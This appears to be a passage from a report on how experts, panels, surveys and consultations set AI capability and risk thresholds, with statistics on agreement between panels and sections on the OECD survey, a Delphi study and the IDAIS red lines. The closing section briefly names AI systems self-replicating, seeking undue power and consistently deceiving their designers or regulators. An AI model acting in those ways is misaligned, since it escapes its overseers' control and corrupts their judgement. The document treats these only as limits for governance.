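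When organisers require experts to agree, their agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right. Baret and colleagues warn of groupthink, overconfidence and polarisation, in which discussion pushes a group towards a more extreme position. Discussion can have a large effect even when consensus isn't required. For the 244-minute exercise, one member of Group A raised an estimate from 40% to 55% after talking to two colleagues who both ended at 60%. If this expert had stayed at 40% and every other final estimate had remained the same, the median would have reached 50% at about 273 minutes instead of 218. The mean would have moved much less, from 260 minutes to 276. We can't tell from the published figures whether the colleagues had a good argument or the expert just didn't want to disagree with them.

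Experts should try to agree on definitions and evidence, so that their answers can be compared, but remain free to disagree about the probabilities. If a panel reaches a consensus, it should still publish the private estimates its members gave before the discussion.

Majority voting is quick and transparent, and a lone extremist can't move the result far. The OECD team counted both simple and two-thirds majorities. In the Cybench pilot, a simple majority vote on whether the chance of success is at least 50% would put the threshold at 218 minutes, the same as the median. A two-thirds majority would set no threshold, because it needs four of the five experts and neither member of Group B reached 50%, even for the hardest exercise. Voting also discards useful information, because an expert who says 51% counts as much as one who says 99%.

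Votes on separate stages of an attack can contradict the panel's view of the whole attack. Suppose an attacker must break into a network and then avoid detection, and three experts vote on whether a model makes each stage possible. The first says yes to both, the second only to breaking in, and the third only to avoiding detection. Each stage gets two of the three votes, so the panel appears to believe that the attack is possible, although two of its members think it would fail. The organisers can avoid this problem by asking for probabilities instead and multiplying each expert's estimates for the two stages before pooling the results.

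## Whether a second panel would draw the same line

A pooling rule can only combine the answers of the people who took part. Four judges might all put a cut score between 13 and 15, while four other specialists given the same question might all put it between 9 and 11. Organisers who convene a single panel can measure how closely its members agree, but not whether a second panel would agree with them.

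### Two sources of variation

Measurement specialists use generalizability theory to divide the error in a score by source. For a panel of *n* judges, the variance of the average answer is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{panel}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{n}$$

The first term is the variance that would remain between panels even if each had an unlimited number of judges. It arises because organisers recruit through different contacts, moderators run meetings differently, and one panel may hear a persuasive argument that another doesn't. The second term comes from differences between judges on the same panel, and it shrinks as the panel grows.

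In the example with 20 hacking tasks, the four judges' totals had a standard deviation of about 2.9, which gave the cut score of 14 a standard error of 1.5. That calculation assumed no variation between panels. Suppose the standard deviation between panels is 2 tasks, and round the judges' standard deviation to 3.

| Design | Variance | Standard error of the cut score |
|---|---|---|
| One panel of 4 | 4 + 9/4 | 2.5 tasks |
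| One panel of 20 | 4 + 9/20 | 2.1 tasks |
| Two panels of 10 | 4/2 + 9/20 | 1.6 tasks |
| Four panels of 5 | 4/4 + 9/20 | 1.2 tasks |

The last three designs use the same number of experts, but four small panels give a much more precise result than one large panel. If the standard error were 2.5 instead of 1.5, the operating line needed to catch a borderline model 95% of the time would drop from roughly 10 tasks to 9.

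Judges who talk to each other usually end up closer together, which reduces the variation within a panel. But if each panel moves towards its own most persuasive member, the variation between panels grows, and the organisers of a single panel will see only the narrower spread among their own judges.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement between two panels is the percentage of cases on which they reach the same verdict. This can be misleading when most cases are easy. Suppose two panels each classify 100 models and put 10 above the threshold, but only 5 of these are the same models. The panels agree on 90 of the 100 models, yet they disagree on 10 of the 15 that at least one of them placed above the threshold.

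Kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $P_e$ is the rate expected if each panel assigned its verdicts at random, in the same proportions as it actually did. In the example, $P_e$ is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

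Several statistics can measure agreement between panels, with each panel counted as one rater. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, recommends Cohen's kappa for two fixed raters who assign categories, Fleiss' kappa for three or more, and Krippendorff's alpha when some ratings are missing. For two raters who give numbers, he recommends an intraclass correlation that measures whether the numbers match, because two panels could rank every case in the same order while one is consistently stricter.

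Researchers often call a kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate". Caban objects that this scale comes from behavioural science and has no special authority for AI. He proposes a minimum Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80 for scoring that decides whether a system may be deployed. His figure is also a convention, but it is a more suitable starting point when a wrong verdict would have serious consequences.

### Repeated panels in medicine and examinations

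Medicine provides one of the clearest tests of whole panels. In the RAND/UCLA method, specialists rate how appropriate a medical procedure is in various clinical scenarios, on a scale from 1 to 9. *SEaRCH™ expert panel process* describes a rule that classifies the procedure as inappropriate if the median rating is from 1 to 3 and the panel does not disagree. Under one definition, the panel disagrees if one member chose 1 and another chose 9.

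In *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) convened three nine-member panels on hysterectomy and three on coronary revascularisation, which restores blood flow to the heart. They drew the members by stratified random sampling from specialists nominated by medical societies. The three panels on each procedure rated the same scenarios independently.

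| Verdict | Agreement between panels | Three-way kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary revascularisation is inappropriate | 94–96% | 0.52 |
| Coronary revascularisation is necessary | 92–93% | 0.83 |
| Hysterectomy is inappropriate | 70–88% | 0.51 |

The two "inappropriate" verdicts have almost the same kappa, although the coronary panels agreed much more often. The kappas imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 90% of the coronary scenarios but only about 54% of the hysterectomy ones.

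When the researchers applied each panel's criteria to patients who had undergone the procedures, the proportion of cases classified as inappropriate varied by 100% between panels, so one panel's criteria could label about twice as many operations inappropriate as another's. The proportion classified as necessary varied by 20%. Shekelle and colleagues concluded that the criteria may help to compare populations but should not be used alone to direct the care of individual patients. Using a capability threshold is more like directing an individual patient's care, because a company applies the threshold to one model at a time.

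Exam boards have come closer to running the test a capability threshold would need, which is to repeat the exercise with different panels. Clauser, Margolis and Clauser (2014), in *An Examination of the Replicability of Angoff Standard Setting Results*, compared six standard-setting exercises, each with three panels. The choice of panel made a negligible difference in some exercises, but accounted for a large part of the error in four of the six. They advise treating the variability within a single panel as a lower bound on the variability to expect from repeating the exercise.

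The true figure can be far above that lower bound. In *Standard setting for dental knowledge tests* (2025), Ho, Abu Kassim and colleagues divided 12 lecturers at a Malaysian dental faculty into two groups of six, matched by experience, discipline and other characteristics. Both groups used the Angoff method on the same 20 multiple-choice questions, with three rounds of ratings and a discussion before the third. The median pass mark was 49.75% in one group and 66.12% in the other, or roughly 10 and 13 questions out of 20.

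In both groups, the middle half of the judges' pass marks spanned only 3.31 percentage points. If the marks followed a normal distribution, an organiser who saw only one group would have calculated a standard error of about 1 point, although the other group's pass mark was 16 points away. Each group had its own moderator, so the study can't separate the moderators' influence from the judges' views. On short-answer questions, the pass marks were 51.75% and 58%. The difference was not statistically significant, but with six judges per group, the test could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

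Panels can also agree closely. Dalum, Paulsson and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency between inter-institutional panels using a three-level Angoff-standard setting in licensure tests*, had panels from two Swedish universities rate the same 267 questions from three licensing exams for dentists. One panel's pass marks ranged from 73% to 75% and the other's from 72% to 74%. The judges rated the questions individually, without training or a meeting, so discussion could not have made the panels diverge. Both universities also train dentists for the same national degree. AI panels would rarely share such a clear picture of the person or model they are judging.

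### Resampling one panel

Some researchers have studied stability without a second panel. Akins, Tolson and Cole (2005), in *Stability of response characteristics of a Delphi panel*, asked 23 specialists in healthcare quality to rate the importance of 54 items from 1 to 4. A computer then drew 1,000 and 2,000 new samples from their first-round answers, with replacement, so a sample could repeat some answers and omit others. The averages barely changed, and Akins and colleagues concluded that small panels of similarly trained experts give reliable results.

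This conclusion is stronger than Akins and colleagues' method allows. When a computer repeatedly resamples one set of answers, the averages will centre on the original average whether or not other experts would agree. Akins and colleagues also took a fall in the standard deviation as a sign of stability. For the first item it fell from 0.568 to about 0.116, but the second figure is the standard deviation of the resampled averages, not of the individual answers. The usual standard error formula gives almost the same number without any resampling, 0.568 / √23 ≈ 0.118.

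All 23 specialists knew the same management framework, so any error they had learned with it would appear in every sample. The study therefore provides information only about the between-judge term, not the between-panel term. Murray and colleagues cite it when discussing the small sample in their Cybench pilot, but they had only five usable answers for each of the three hardest exercises, and Akins and colleagues themselves warn that resampling may be inaccurate with fewer than 20 people.

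In *Sample size in multistakeholder Delphi surveys*, Manyara, Purvis and colleagues (2024) resampled three larger surveys, each with 175 to 553 participants. On average, a sample of 20 people reproduced the full survey's median on 68% of the items, and a sample of 60 did so on 81%. Increasing the sample from 80 to 160 raised the figure by only 3 percentage points. These results are a reason for caution about small panels, but the researchers again compared people recruited for the same survey, using answers from before any discussion.

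### The two groups in the Cybench pilot

The Cybench pilot appears to be the only published exercise in which two groups of experts answered the same question, one that could be used to set an AI capability threshold. Both groups had the same materials and procedure, and each included people from the public and private sectors. This table gives the average estimates before and after each discussion, counting only the experts whose answers the researchers kept.

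| Fastest human solution | Group A, first | Group A, final | Group B, first | Group B, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123 minutes | 40% | 39% | 30% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 51.7% | 58.3% | 33.5% | 33% |
| 330 minutes | 70% | 71.7% | 37.5% | 38% |

With the same 50% limit as in the comparison of pooling rules, Group A's final estimates put the threshold at

$$123 + \frac{50 - 39}{58.3 - 39}\times(244 - 123) \approx 192 \text{ minutes}$$

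Group B's estimates stay below 50% across the tested range. A model that could reliably solve exercises of up to 200 minutes would therefore need stronger safeguards according to one group but not the other.

Agreement within the groups did not reveal this. The two remaining members of Group B gave identical final answers for each of the three hardest exercises, so an organiser who had convened only Group B would have seen perfect agreement on them.

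It is hard to tell whether the groups differed from the start or came to differ through discussion. Before either group discussed the second exercise, first estimates for it averaged 43% in Group A and 27% in Group B. But both groups had already discussed the first exercise, which could have influenced these estimates. Before giving a first estimate for the hardest exercise, one member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think more about whether an exercise resembled a real network and less about whether it was hard.

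The comparison can't support a firm conclusion because one group had only three experts and the other only two. Five people can be divided into groups of three and two in ten ways, so even if the groups had no effect on anyone's answers, a random division would put the two lowest estimates together in the smaller group one time in ten. The pilot is a good reason to run a larger test, but its 34-point gap on the hardest exercise is not a reliable estimate of how much AI panels usually differ.

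### A feasible replication test

Raman and colleagues ask that evaluators with the same resources reach the same finding. This is reasonable, but two evaluators could meet the demand by applying a cut score of 14 that another panel would have set at 10. The demand should also apply to the panels that set the threshold.

A replication test could be fairly small:

1. Three organisations each recruit a panel of six, using the same written criteria but their own contacts. Randomly dividing one list of experts would be easier, but it wouldn't reveal the effect of who drew up the list.
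2. Every panel receives the same evidence pack, with the same test results, attack scenario and cut-off date for new information. Without this, a difference is hard to interpret, as with the opposed findings that agencies have reached on the weedkiller glyphosate.
3. The body with a mandate fixes the tolerable risk before the panels meet, so that they can disagree only about the facts.
4. The same moderator runs every panel from a script. Experts record private estimates before and after the discussion, which shows whether the panels started apart or moved apart.
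5. The organisers apply a pooling rule chosen in advance and compare the results before any panel sees another's answers.
6. The panels then hold a joint session to exchange their reasons and revise their estimates. The organisers publish the thresholds from before and after this session.

Recruiting 18 experts would be difficult but possible. At the participation rates of the Cybench pilot and SaferAI's later cyber study, the organisers would need to invite about 50 to 90 people.

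Three panels give a much better estimate of the variation between panels than two, which provide only one difference to estimate it from. If panels' thresholds follow a normal distribution, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation is about 32 times the observed value with two panels, about six times with three, and just under four times with four. Two panels can reveal a serious disagreement, but if their thresholds are close, that is only weak evidence that a third panel would agree. Asking every panel about several thresholds, for example in phishing, malware and network attacks, would provide more information without requiring more people.

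The organisers should also decide in advance how much agreement is enough, so that they can't look at a gap of three tasks and decide afterwards that it is small. *Engaging Patients and Caregivers Managing Rare Diseases to Improve the Methods*, a plan for a study with two online panels, sets its standard in advance, requiring 70% agreement and a kappa that is at least moderate. It notes that earlier panels rarely did better than moderate. The standard for a capability threshold should be stricter, because the two panels in the example with 100 models would pass this one, with 90% agreement and a kappa of 0.44, even though they agreed on only half of the models that each considered dangerous.

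A criterion based on time would be easier to connect to a decision. Suppose that the best models gain two tasks on the 20-task test every six months. If one panel sets the cut score at 12 and another at 14, the second panel's score would require safeguards about six months later. The body with a mandate could decide that a delay of up to three months is acceptable, so the panels' cut scores may differ by no more than one task.

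The panels should also give verdicts on a set of real or invented models, many of them near the likely threshold, because even careless panels will agree about models that are obviously harmless or obviously dangerous. If the panels fail the criterion, the organisers should publish every panel's threshold and treat models between the lowest and highest as undecided. Reporting only the average would hide that competent panels disagree about these models.

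### When panels agree and are all wrong

A critic could object that replication measures agreement and not truth. Several panels may read the same papers, trust the same benchmark and overlook the same method of attack. The error in the average of *k* panels, each with *n* judges, has a third part:

$$\text{expected squared error} = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{panel}}}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{kn}$$

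Here *b* is the error that all the panels share, and adding judges or panels cannot reduce it. If every panel tends to set the cut score 3 tasks too high, four panels of five judges would have a typical error of about 3.2 tasks, but the error estimated from their own results would be only 1.2 tasks.

The Swedish panels that agreed so well may have had this problem. Their ratings correlated at 0.88 with each other, but only at 0.49 and 0.45 with how well candidates did on the questions. For prosthodontics, which covers crowns and dentures, the correlation between the panels was also 0.88, but their correlations with the candidates' results were only 0.15 and 0.06. These low correlations don't prove that the panels were wrong, because the judges were thinking of a dentist who only just deserves to pass, while the actual candidates were of mixed ability. But they do suggest that the two panels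 shared a view of what is difficult that the results only partly supported. Caban makes the same point about AI tests, that if a signal is distorted, people who agree on it share the distortion.

The objection is correct, but disagreement between panels is still informative. If two panels answer the same factual question and set cut scores of 10 and 14, at least one must be wrong by two tasks or more, wherever the right answer is. For the hardest Cybench exercise, at least one group's average must be wrong by about 17 percentage points or more. Replication can therefore show that a threshold is unreliable, though it can't prove that a threshold is correct.

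Organisers can make agreement more informative by recruiting panels that are less likely to share an error. One panel might consist mainly of people who investigate real intrusions, and another of people who test AI models. If they agree, the result is less likely to reflect a mistake peculiar to one profession, though both could still be making the same mistake. If they disagree, the joint session can show which evidence each profession relies on.

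Organisers can ask every panel to predict the result of an unpublished trial in which teams with ordinary skills use a model to create malware. If all the panels predict about 14 successes in 20 attempts and the trial produces five, the organisers will know that the panels share an error, however closely their thresholds match.

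## Surveys and public consultations on AI thresholds

Even three panels of six include only 18 specialists, and specialists can't say how much risk the public will accept. Surveys and consultations reach far more people, though many respondents never hear the arguments of those who disagree with them. Researchers have used them to ask how to set thresholds, how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and how much risk people would tolerate. Readers can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

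### The 2024 survey on how to set thresholds

In September and October 2024, researchers from the OECD, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the University of Oxford surveyed specialists on thresholds for advanced AI. Schuett and colleagues published the results in August 2025. They invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 AI researchers from outside it. Of these 379 people, 166 took part. Respondents rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

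| Statement | Mean |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify whether a system exceeds a threshold | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies should set them together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set them | −1.43 |
| Threat models should inform capability thresholds | 1.05 |
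| Studies of human uplift should inform capability thresholds | 0.61 |

Respondents disagreed more strongly with letting companies set thresholds alone than with any other statement, although companies largely do this today. They preferred stakeholder panels that would include governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected. But the statement about panels didn't specify how a panel would reach a decision, so those who agreed with it may have been thinking of anything from a Delphi study to a committee that negotiates a compromise.

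Support fell as the consequences of crossing a capability threshold became more burdensome. The mean was 1.21 for using these thresholds to decide whether a system needs extra safeguards, 0.79 for deciding whether to release it, 0.71 for whether to withdraw it, and 0.50 for whether to pause development. The statement about pausing was also among the most divisive, with a standard deviation of 0.96.

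Respondents were most divided over whether some thresholds should depend on training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. The mean response was 0.28 and the standard deviation was 0.97, about what would result if 64% somewhat agreed and 36% somewhat disagreed. Respondents were much less divided over whether thresholds should be numerical, but 32% neither agreed nor disagreed, the highest share for any statement.

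Respondents rated each statement separately, so they did not have to choose between methods. They gave almost equal support to basing risk thresholds on expert opinion about acceptable risk (0.63), on limits from other industries (0.61) and on cost-benefit analysis (0.59). Someone could agree with all three, even though the resulting limits might differ by a factor of thousands.

People in the private sector gave noticeably different answers to some questions:

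| Statement | Private sector | Other sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute should help identify systems that need closer scrutiny | −0.17 | 0.79 |
| Models that anyone can download should have separate thresholds | −0.42 | 0.52 |
| Companies should notify an independent public body when a system exceeds a capability threshold | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| The limits of existing tests make it hard to set and apply capability thresholds | 0.67 | 1.45 |
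| Capability thresholds should follow from risk thresholds | −0.08 | 0.70 |

These differences may arise because people who run tests every day know them better and so trust them more, or because their employers have a commercial interest in the tests looking adequate. The groups also seem to have been small. The private-sector averages are all multiples of 1/12 and the others are all multiples of 1/33, which suggests that the comparison included only about 12 people from the private sector and 33 others. In a group of 12, one person switching from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" would lower the average by a third of a point.

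### What the survey can and can't support

Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part, and those with strong views on thresholds were probably more likely to answer. If 80% of respondents agree with a statement, the share of all invitees who agree could be anywhere from 35% to 91%, depending on the views of the 213 who didn't respond. The invitees weren't a random sample of AI experts either, since most of them already advised the OECD.

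Schuett and colleagues also warn that their survey may have implied that thresholds are desirable, because it never asked whether they are appropriate, or for which problems. Some participants questioned their desirability in the comments. An opponent of thresholds can still agree that any threshold should be verifiable, so the mean of 1.56 doesn't show support for having thresholds at all.

Some of the wording was also ambiguous. Respondents strongly agreed that thresholds should be "future-proof" (1.47), which the researchers defined as updated periodically. The researchers acknowledge that the word can also mean able to survive technological change, and respondents who read it that way may have wanted thresholds that never need updating.

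The survey is therefore useful evidence about procedure, especially about who should not be in charge alone. It can't help anyone decide where to set a threshold, because none of its 98 statements proposed a specific level of ability or a tolerable probability of harm.

### The public consultation

The OECD also held a public consultation on its website from 26 July to 1 October 2024, and 45 people responded. They answered six open questions, including how governments or companies could identify specific thresholds and what to require of systems that exceed them.

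Two policy analysts labelled the comments by theme so that they could be counted. They identified themes and drafted a coding manual, then each labelled the comments independently. A comment could have several labels on most topics, but only one on whether compute thresholds and other thresholds complement each other. The analysts then met to merge similar labels, checked how well they agreed and resolved the remaining differences.

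Twenty-six people, most of those who discussed compute thresholds, wanted to combine them with other kinds of threshold. Nineteen saw value in capability thresholds and 13 in risk thresholds, though one participant objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". As ways to set thresholds, 12 people mentioned expert assessment, 10 scenario planning and 8 public consultation. Participants chose what to bring up, so the 33 who didn't mention expert assessment weren't necessarily against it.

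The consultation was open to the public but attracted many specialists. The OECD announced it in a blog post, by email and on LinkedIn. Participants included Lennart Heim and Sara Hooker, who had written or co-written two of the three publications that participants recommended most often. At least three participants also took part in the expert survey. Consultations like this are useful for finding arguments that the organisers overlooked, but they don't reliably measure how many people support those arguments.

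### A Delphi study of catastrophic harm

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, led from MIT and the University of Queensland and published in June 2026, was about harm rather than thresholds. From September to November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for the next five years. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

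Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Five remained above 10% even with precautions:

| Risk | Chance of a catastrophic outcome with precautions |
|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 12% |
| Environmental harm | 12% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 11% |
| Centralisation of power | 11% |

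These percentages depend heavily on the definition of "catastrophic", which includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy. If the first two are treated as equivalent, a life is worth only $100,000. The financial threshold is also fairly low for cybercrime, which already causes about $500 billion in damage a year by the estimate cited earlier. If an expert added up losses over the five years, AI would only need to increase the damage by 4% to reach the threshold. Saeri and colleagues had already raised it from $10 billion after a pilot study, because some risks were causing more damage than that every year.

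The study also ranks the risks by average severity on a scale from 1 to 5, which can be misleading. A risk that is certain to cause "substantial" harm scores 3, and so does one with an equal chance of causing negligible or catastrophic harm. But the first risk would cause a financial loss of at most $100 million, while the second has an expected loss of at least $50 billion. For setting thresholds, the chance of a catastrophe is more informative than the average severity.

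The chances for different risks can't simply be added up. In its announcement of the results, the University of Queensland (2026) said the experts saw at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI within five years, but the researchers did not ask them for a combined figure. If the estimates are consistent with each other, the combined chance must be at least as high as the highest single estimate, 21.5% for dangerous capabilities under business as usual. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the combined chance would be 85%. The combined chance could be anywhere in a wide range because the same event might count under several risks.

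The study also can't show how capable a model must be to pose a given risk. The 21.5% figure covers every model that may appear by 2030, however capable. To help set a capability threshold, the researchers would have to ask how likely harm is at each of several stated capability levels, as the Forecasting Research Institute did for epidemics.

### Where the 10% line comes from

Saeri and colleagues call 10% a "descriptive reference level" for comparing risks, not an objective threshold, and warn that small changes in their definitions could move a risk across it. Sampling error alone could have moved some risks across 10%. For example, the estimate for false information was 12.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.9% to 18.1%.

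Later in the paper, however, the researchers write that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under many risk-governance frameworks, and they cite American guidelines on dam safety. The panel estimated the likelihood and severity of harm, but nobody asked its members how much harm they would accept. The "intolerable" judgement therefore depends on a threshold set for dams and on the researchers' decision to apply it to AI.

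The verdict may still be right. A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year, and the most lenient industrial limit mentioned earlier, a British standard, is one in a million a year. The estimates are roughly 20,000 times that limit, so they could be far too high and still exceed it. But the British standard covers only deaths, whereas the panel's estimates combine deaths with financial, political and other harm. A body with a mandate would need a separate estimate for deaths and would have to decide which limit to apply.

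### How the choice of respondents changes the estimate

To join the Delphi study, experts needed at least two years of relevant work, for instance in AI safety or governance, or three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. Of the 826 people invited directly or on a colleague's recommendation, 163 completed the survey. The researchers also recruited through professional networks and a self-nomination form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such volunteers may be more worried than other experts, especially about the risks they specialise in. Only nine respondents said they worked for a frontier AI company, so the panel included few people with direct knowledge of unreleased models.

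Another survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that those least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophic risk. Requiring panelists to have experience in AI safety therefore probably raises a panel's risk estimates. This doesn't mean the estimates are too high, because people may become more worried as they learn about the risks. But people who are already worried may also be more likely to study them.

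Survey results can vary widely between samples. At a public event at Harvard, the median estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly severe loss of power, was around 50%. The median answer to a similar question in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) suggests several likely reasons for the difference, including the self-selected audience, changes to the wording and answer options, and more than two years of progress in AI.

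The 2023 survey had its own selection problem, because only 2,778 of about 20,000 invited researchers took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many questions took the perspective of people who believe AI threatens humanity's existence. If many other sceptics refused for the same reason, the 5% median is too high.

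Organisers can check for self-selection bias by offering to pay, say, 100 randomly chosen non-respondents to answer a few of the main questions. If most of them accept and their answers resemble those of the original respondents, self-selection probably made little difference.

### How much risk the public would accept

Many public surveys measure how worried people are about AI, not how much risk they would accept. In a text-message poll of 1,413 Australians, Roy Morgan (2025) found that one in four believed AI presents a risk of human extinction within two decades. In a survey from early 2024, Noetel, Saeri and Graham found that 80% of Australians thought preventing catastrophic risks from AI should be a global priority on par with pandemics and nuclear war. Neither result shows what level of risk people would accept, because a person can believe a risk is real and still accept it for the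 benefits.

A 2025 survey of 933 Australians came closer. The table gives the questions as paraphrased in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026).

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Should AI be at least as safe as commercial aviation? | 94% expect this |
| Would you accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer? | Half would not |
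| Would you support delaying advanced AI by 10 years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%? | 80% would |
| Would you support a delay of 50 years? | A majority would |

A body that based its threshold on one of the two questions would get a very different limit from one that used the other. The risk of dying on a commercial flight is about one in 30 million, and a 1% risk is about 300,000 times as high. Assuming everyone answered both questions, at least 44% of respondents expected AI to be as safe as aviation but did not refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe. These answers are not necessarily inconsistent, because only the question about the 1% risk offered a large benefit, and the risk of one flight is a different kind of quantity from the risk of a whole technology.

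The question about a 10-year delay shows that most people would give up a lot to lower the risk, but it doesn't show how much risk they would accept. Someone who could tolerate a 5% risk might still prefer 0.5%, and someone who found even 0.5% intolerable would probably support the delay too.

Noetel compares the public's aviation standard with experts' estimates and concludes that the risk from AI is at least 4,000 times too high. He is right to take the tolerable level of risk from the public and the estimate from experts, but respondents may not have meant that AI should cause no more deaths than aviation, which causes about 150 a year. They may have wanted strict regulation in general, which would also fit the finding that only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure AI is safe.

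Researchers could get closer to a usable limit by asking people to choose between complete policies, much as citizens in Denver rated hypothetical bullets. One policy might allow a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a disaster that kills 10,000 people and bring a new cancer treatment in five years. Another might reduce the chance to 1 in 10,000 but delay the treatment by three years. From many such choices, researchers could calculate how much delay people would accept for a given reduction in risk.

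Survey designers should check that respondents take the size of the risk into account, for example by asking half of the sample about a 1% risk and the other half about a 0.1% risk. If about 50% reject the risk in both halves, the answers probably reflect a general dislike of catastrophes rather than a limit on acceptable risk. With 933 people, this test would have about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 9 percentage points between the halves.

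### Popular and justified thresholds

Suppose 70% of the public want companies to restrict any model that can give a novice any help with laboratory work. This threshold would be popular but hard to justify as a way of preventing biological attacks, because a model that could only explain how to label test tubes would cross it. A threshold based on a careful estimate of uplift might be easier to defend but much less popular, perhaps because few people had heard of the estimate.

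Respondents to Schuett and colleagues' survey agreed only moderately that the public should have input into thresholds (0.66). They more strongly supported input from the people most affected by the risks (1.04) and from academic and research institutions (1.43). Some worried that the public lacks the technical knowledge to contribute. That is a reason to leave risk estimates to experts, but not the decision about how much risk to tolerate.

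None of the survey's statements on how to justify risk thresholds proposed basing them on what people say they would accept. The closest statement proposed basing them on the risks people take in everyday activities such as driving, and respondents were neutral on it (−0.02). Driving is a poor guide because drivers benefit from the trip and can choose not to make it, whereas an AI disaster could kill people who never used the model.

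Setting a threshold by what the majority will tolerate can also be unfair to those who bear most of the risk. If 90% of people would gain from a model and the other 10% would face nearly all the danger, a majority could accept a risk that most of that 10% reject. Researchers should therefore report the answers of the most exposed groups separately.

In industries such as nuclear energy and aviation, government agencies commonly set the acceptable level of risk by weighing a technology's benefits against its potential harm, according to CFG, a European think tank. Public surveys can inform this decision, particularly if respondents understand what they are accepting. Researchers could survey people, show them the experts' estimates and the main arguments on each side, and then survey them again. If many people change their minds, their first answers were a poor guide to the risk they would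 knowingly accept.

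## Red lines drawn by statements of scientists

Scientists have used public statements to propose red lines for AI, which are limits that apply regardless of safeguards. These statements name only the people who agreed to sign them, whereas a survey also counts those who disagree.

### How the International Dialogues work

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings between scientists from China, North America, Europe and elsewhere. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell convened the first in October 2023 with Ya-Qin Zhang, who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The research organisation FAR.AI ran it with two partners, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). The Safe AI Forum, which takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, has hosted later meetings with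 local partners.

At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants spent the first day discussing research and regulation and agreed on a statement. The next day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. The Venice meeting that September followed a similar pattern. At the fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, participants drafted and signed their statement over three days, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

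The organisers' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, describes these programmes and names the signatories. It gives no rule for choosing participants or settling disputed wording, and it does not list attendees who did not sign. Silicon UK reported that one signatory, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, found "remarkable agreement" in Beijing. However, readers can't check how many participants had reservations.

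The newsletter AI Safety in China counted 24 signatories in Beijing, and the website now lists 25. Ten of the 25 convened the series or were senior figures at the organisations behind the meeting. The list includes executives from the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and ByteDance but nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. An Anthropic researcher signed the Venice statement six months later.

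### The five lines and what came after

The Beijing participants proposed five red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The table paraphrases them and adds the main question a tester would have to answer.

| Red line | What no AI system should do, or be able to do | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Copy or improve itself, or create systems at least as able, without explicit human approval and assistance | How small an improvement counts? |
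| Power seeking | Act to increase its power and influence unduly | What is undue? |
| Weapons | Substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions | How much is substantial, and compared with what? |
| Cyberattacks | Carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | How large a loss, and against which targets? |
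| Deception | Consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross another line | How often is consistently? |

The power-seeking line restricts what a system does, so a test of ability alone can't show whether a model has crossed it. The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception restrict what a system is able to do, which makes them stricter than company thresholds. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with extra protections, but the Beijing cyber line would still rule the model out if it can carry out seriously damaging attacks on its own.

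The signatories knew they had not written a test, and they called for methods to "operationalize these red lines" before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing one. Under their proposal, developers would bear the burden of showing, through rigorous evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems would not cross the lines. Governments would register the largest models and training runs, and countries would gain access to global markets only if their regulations passed an international audit.

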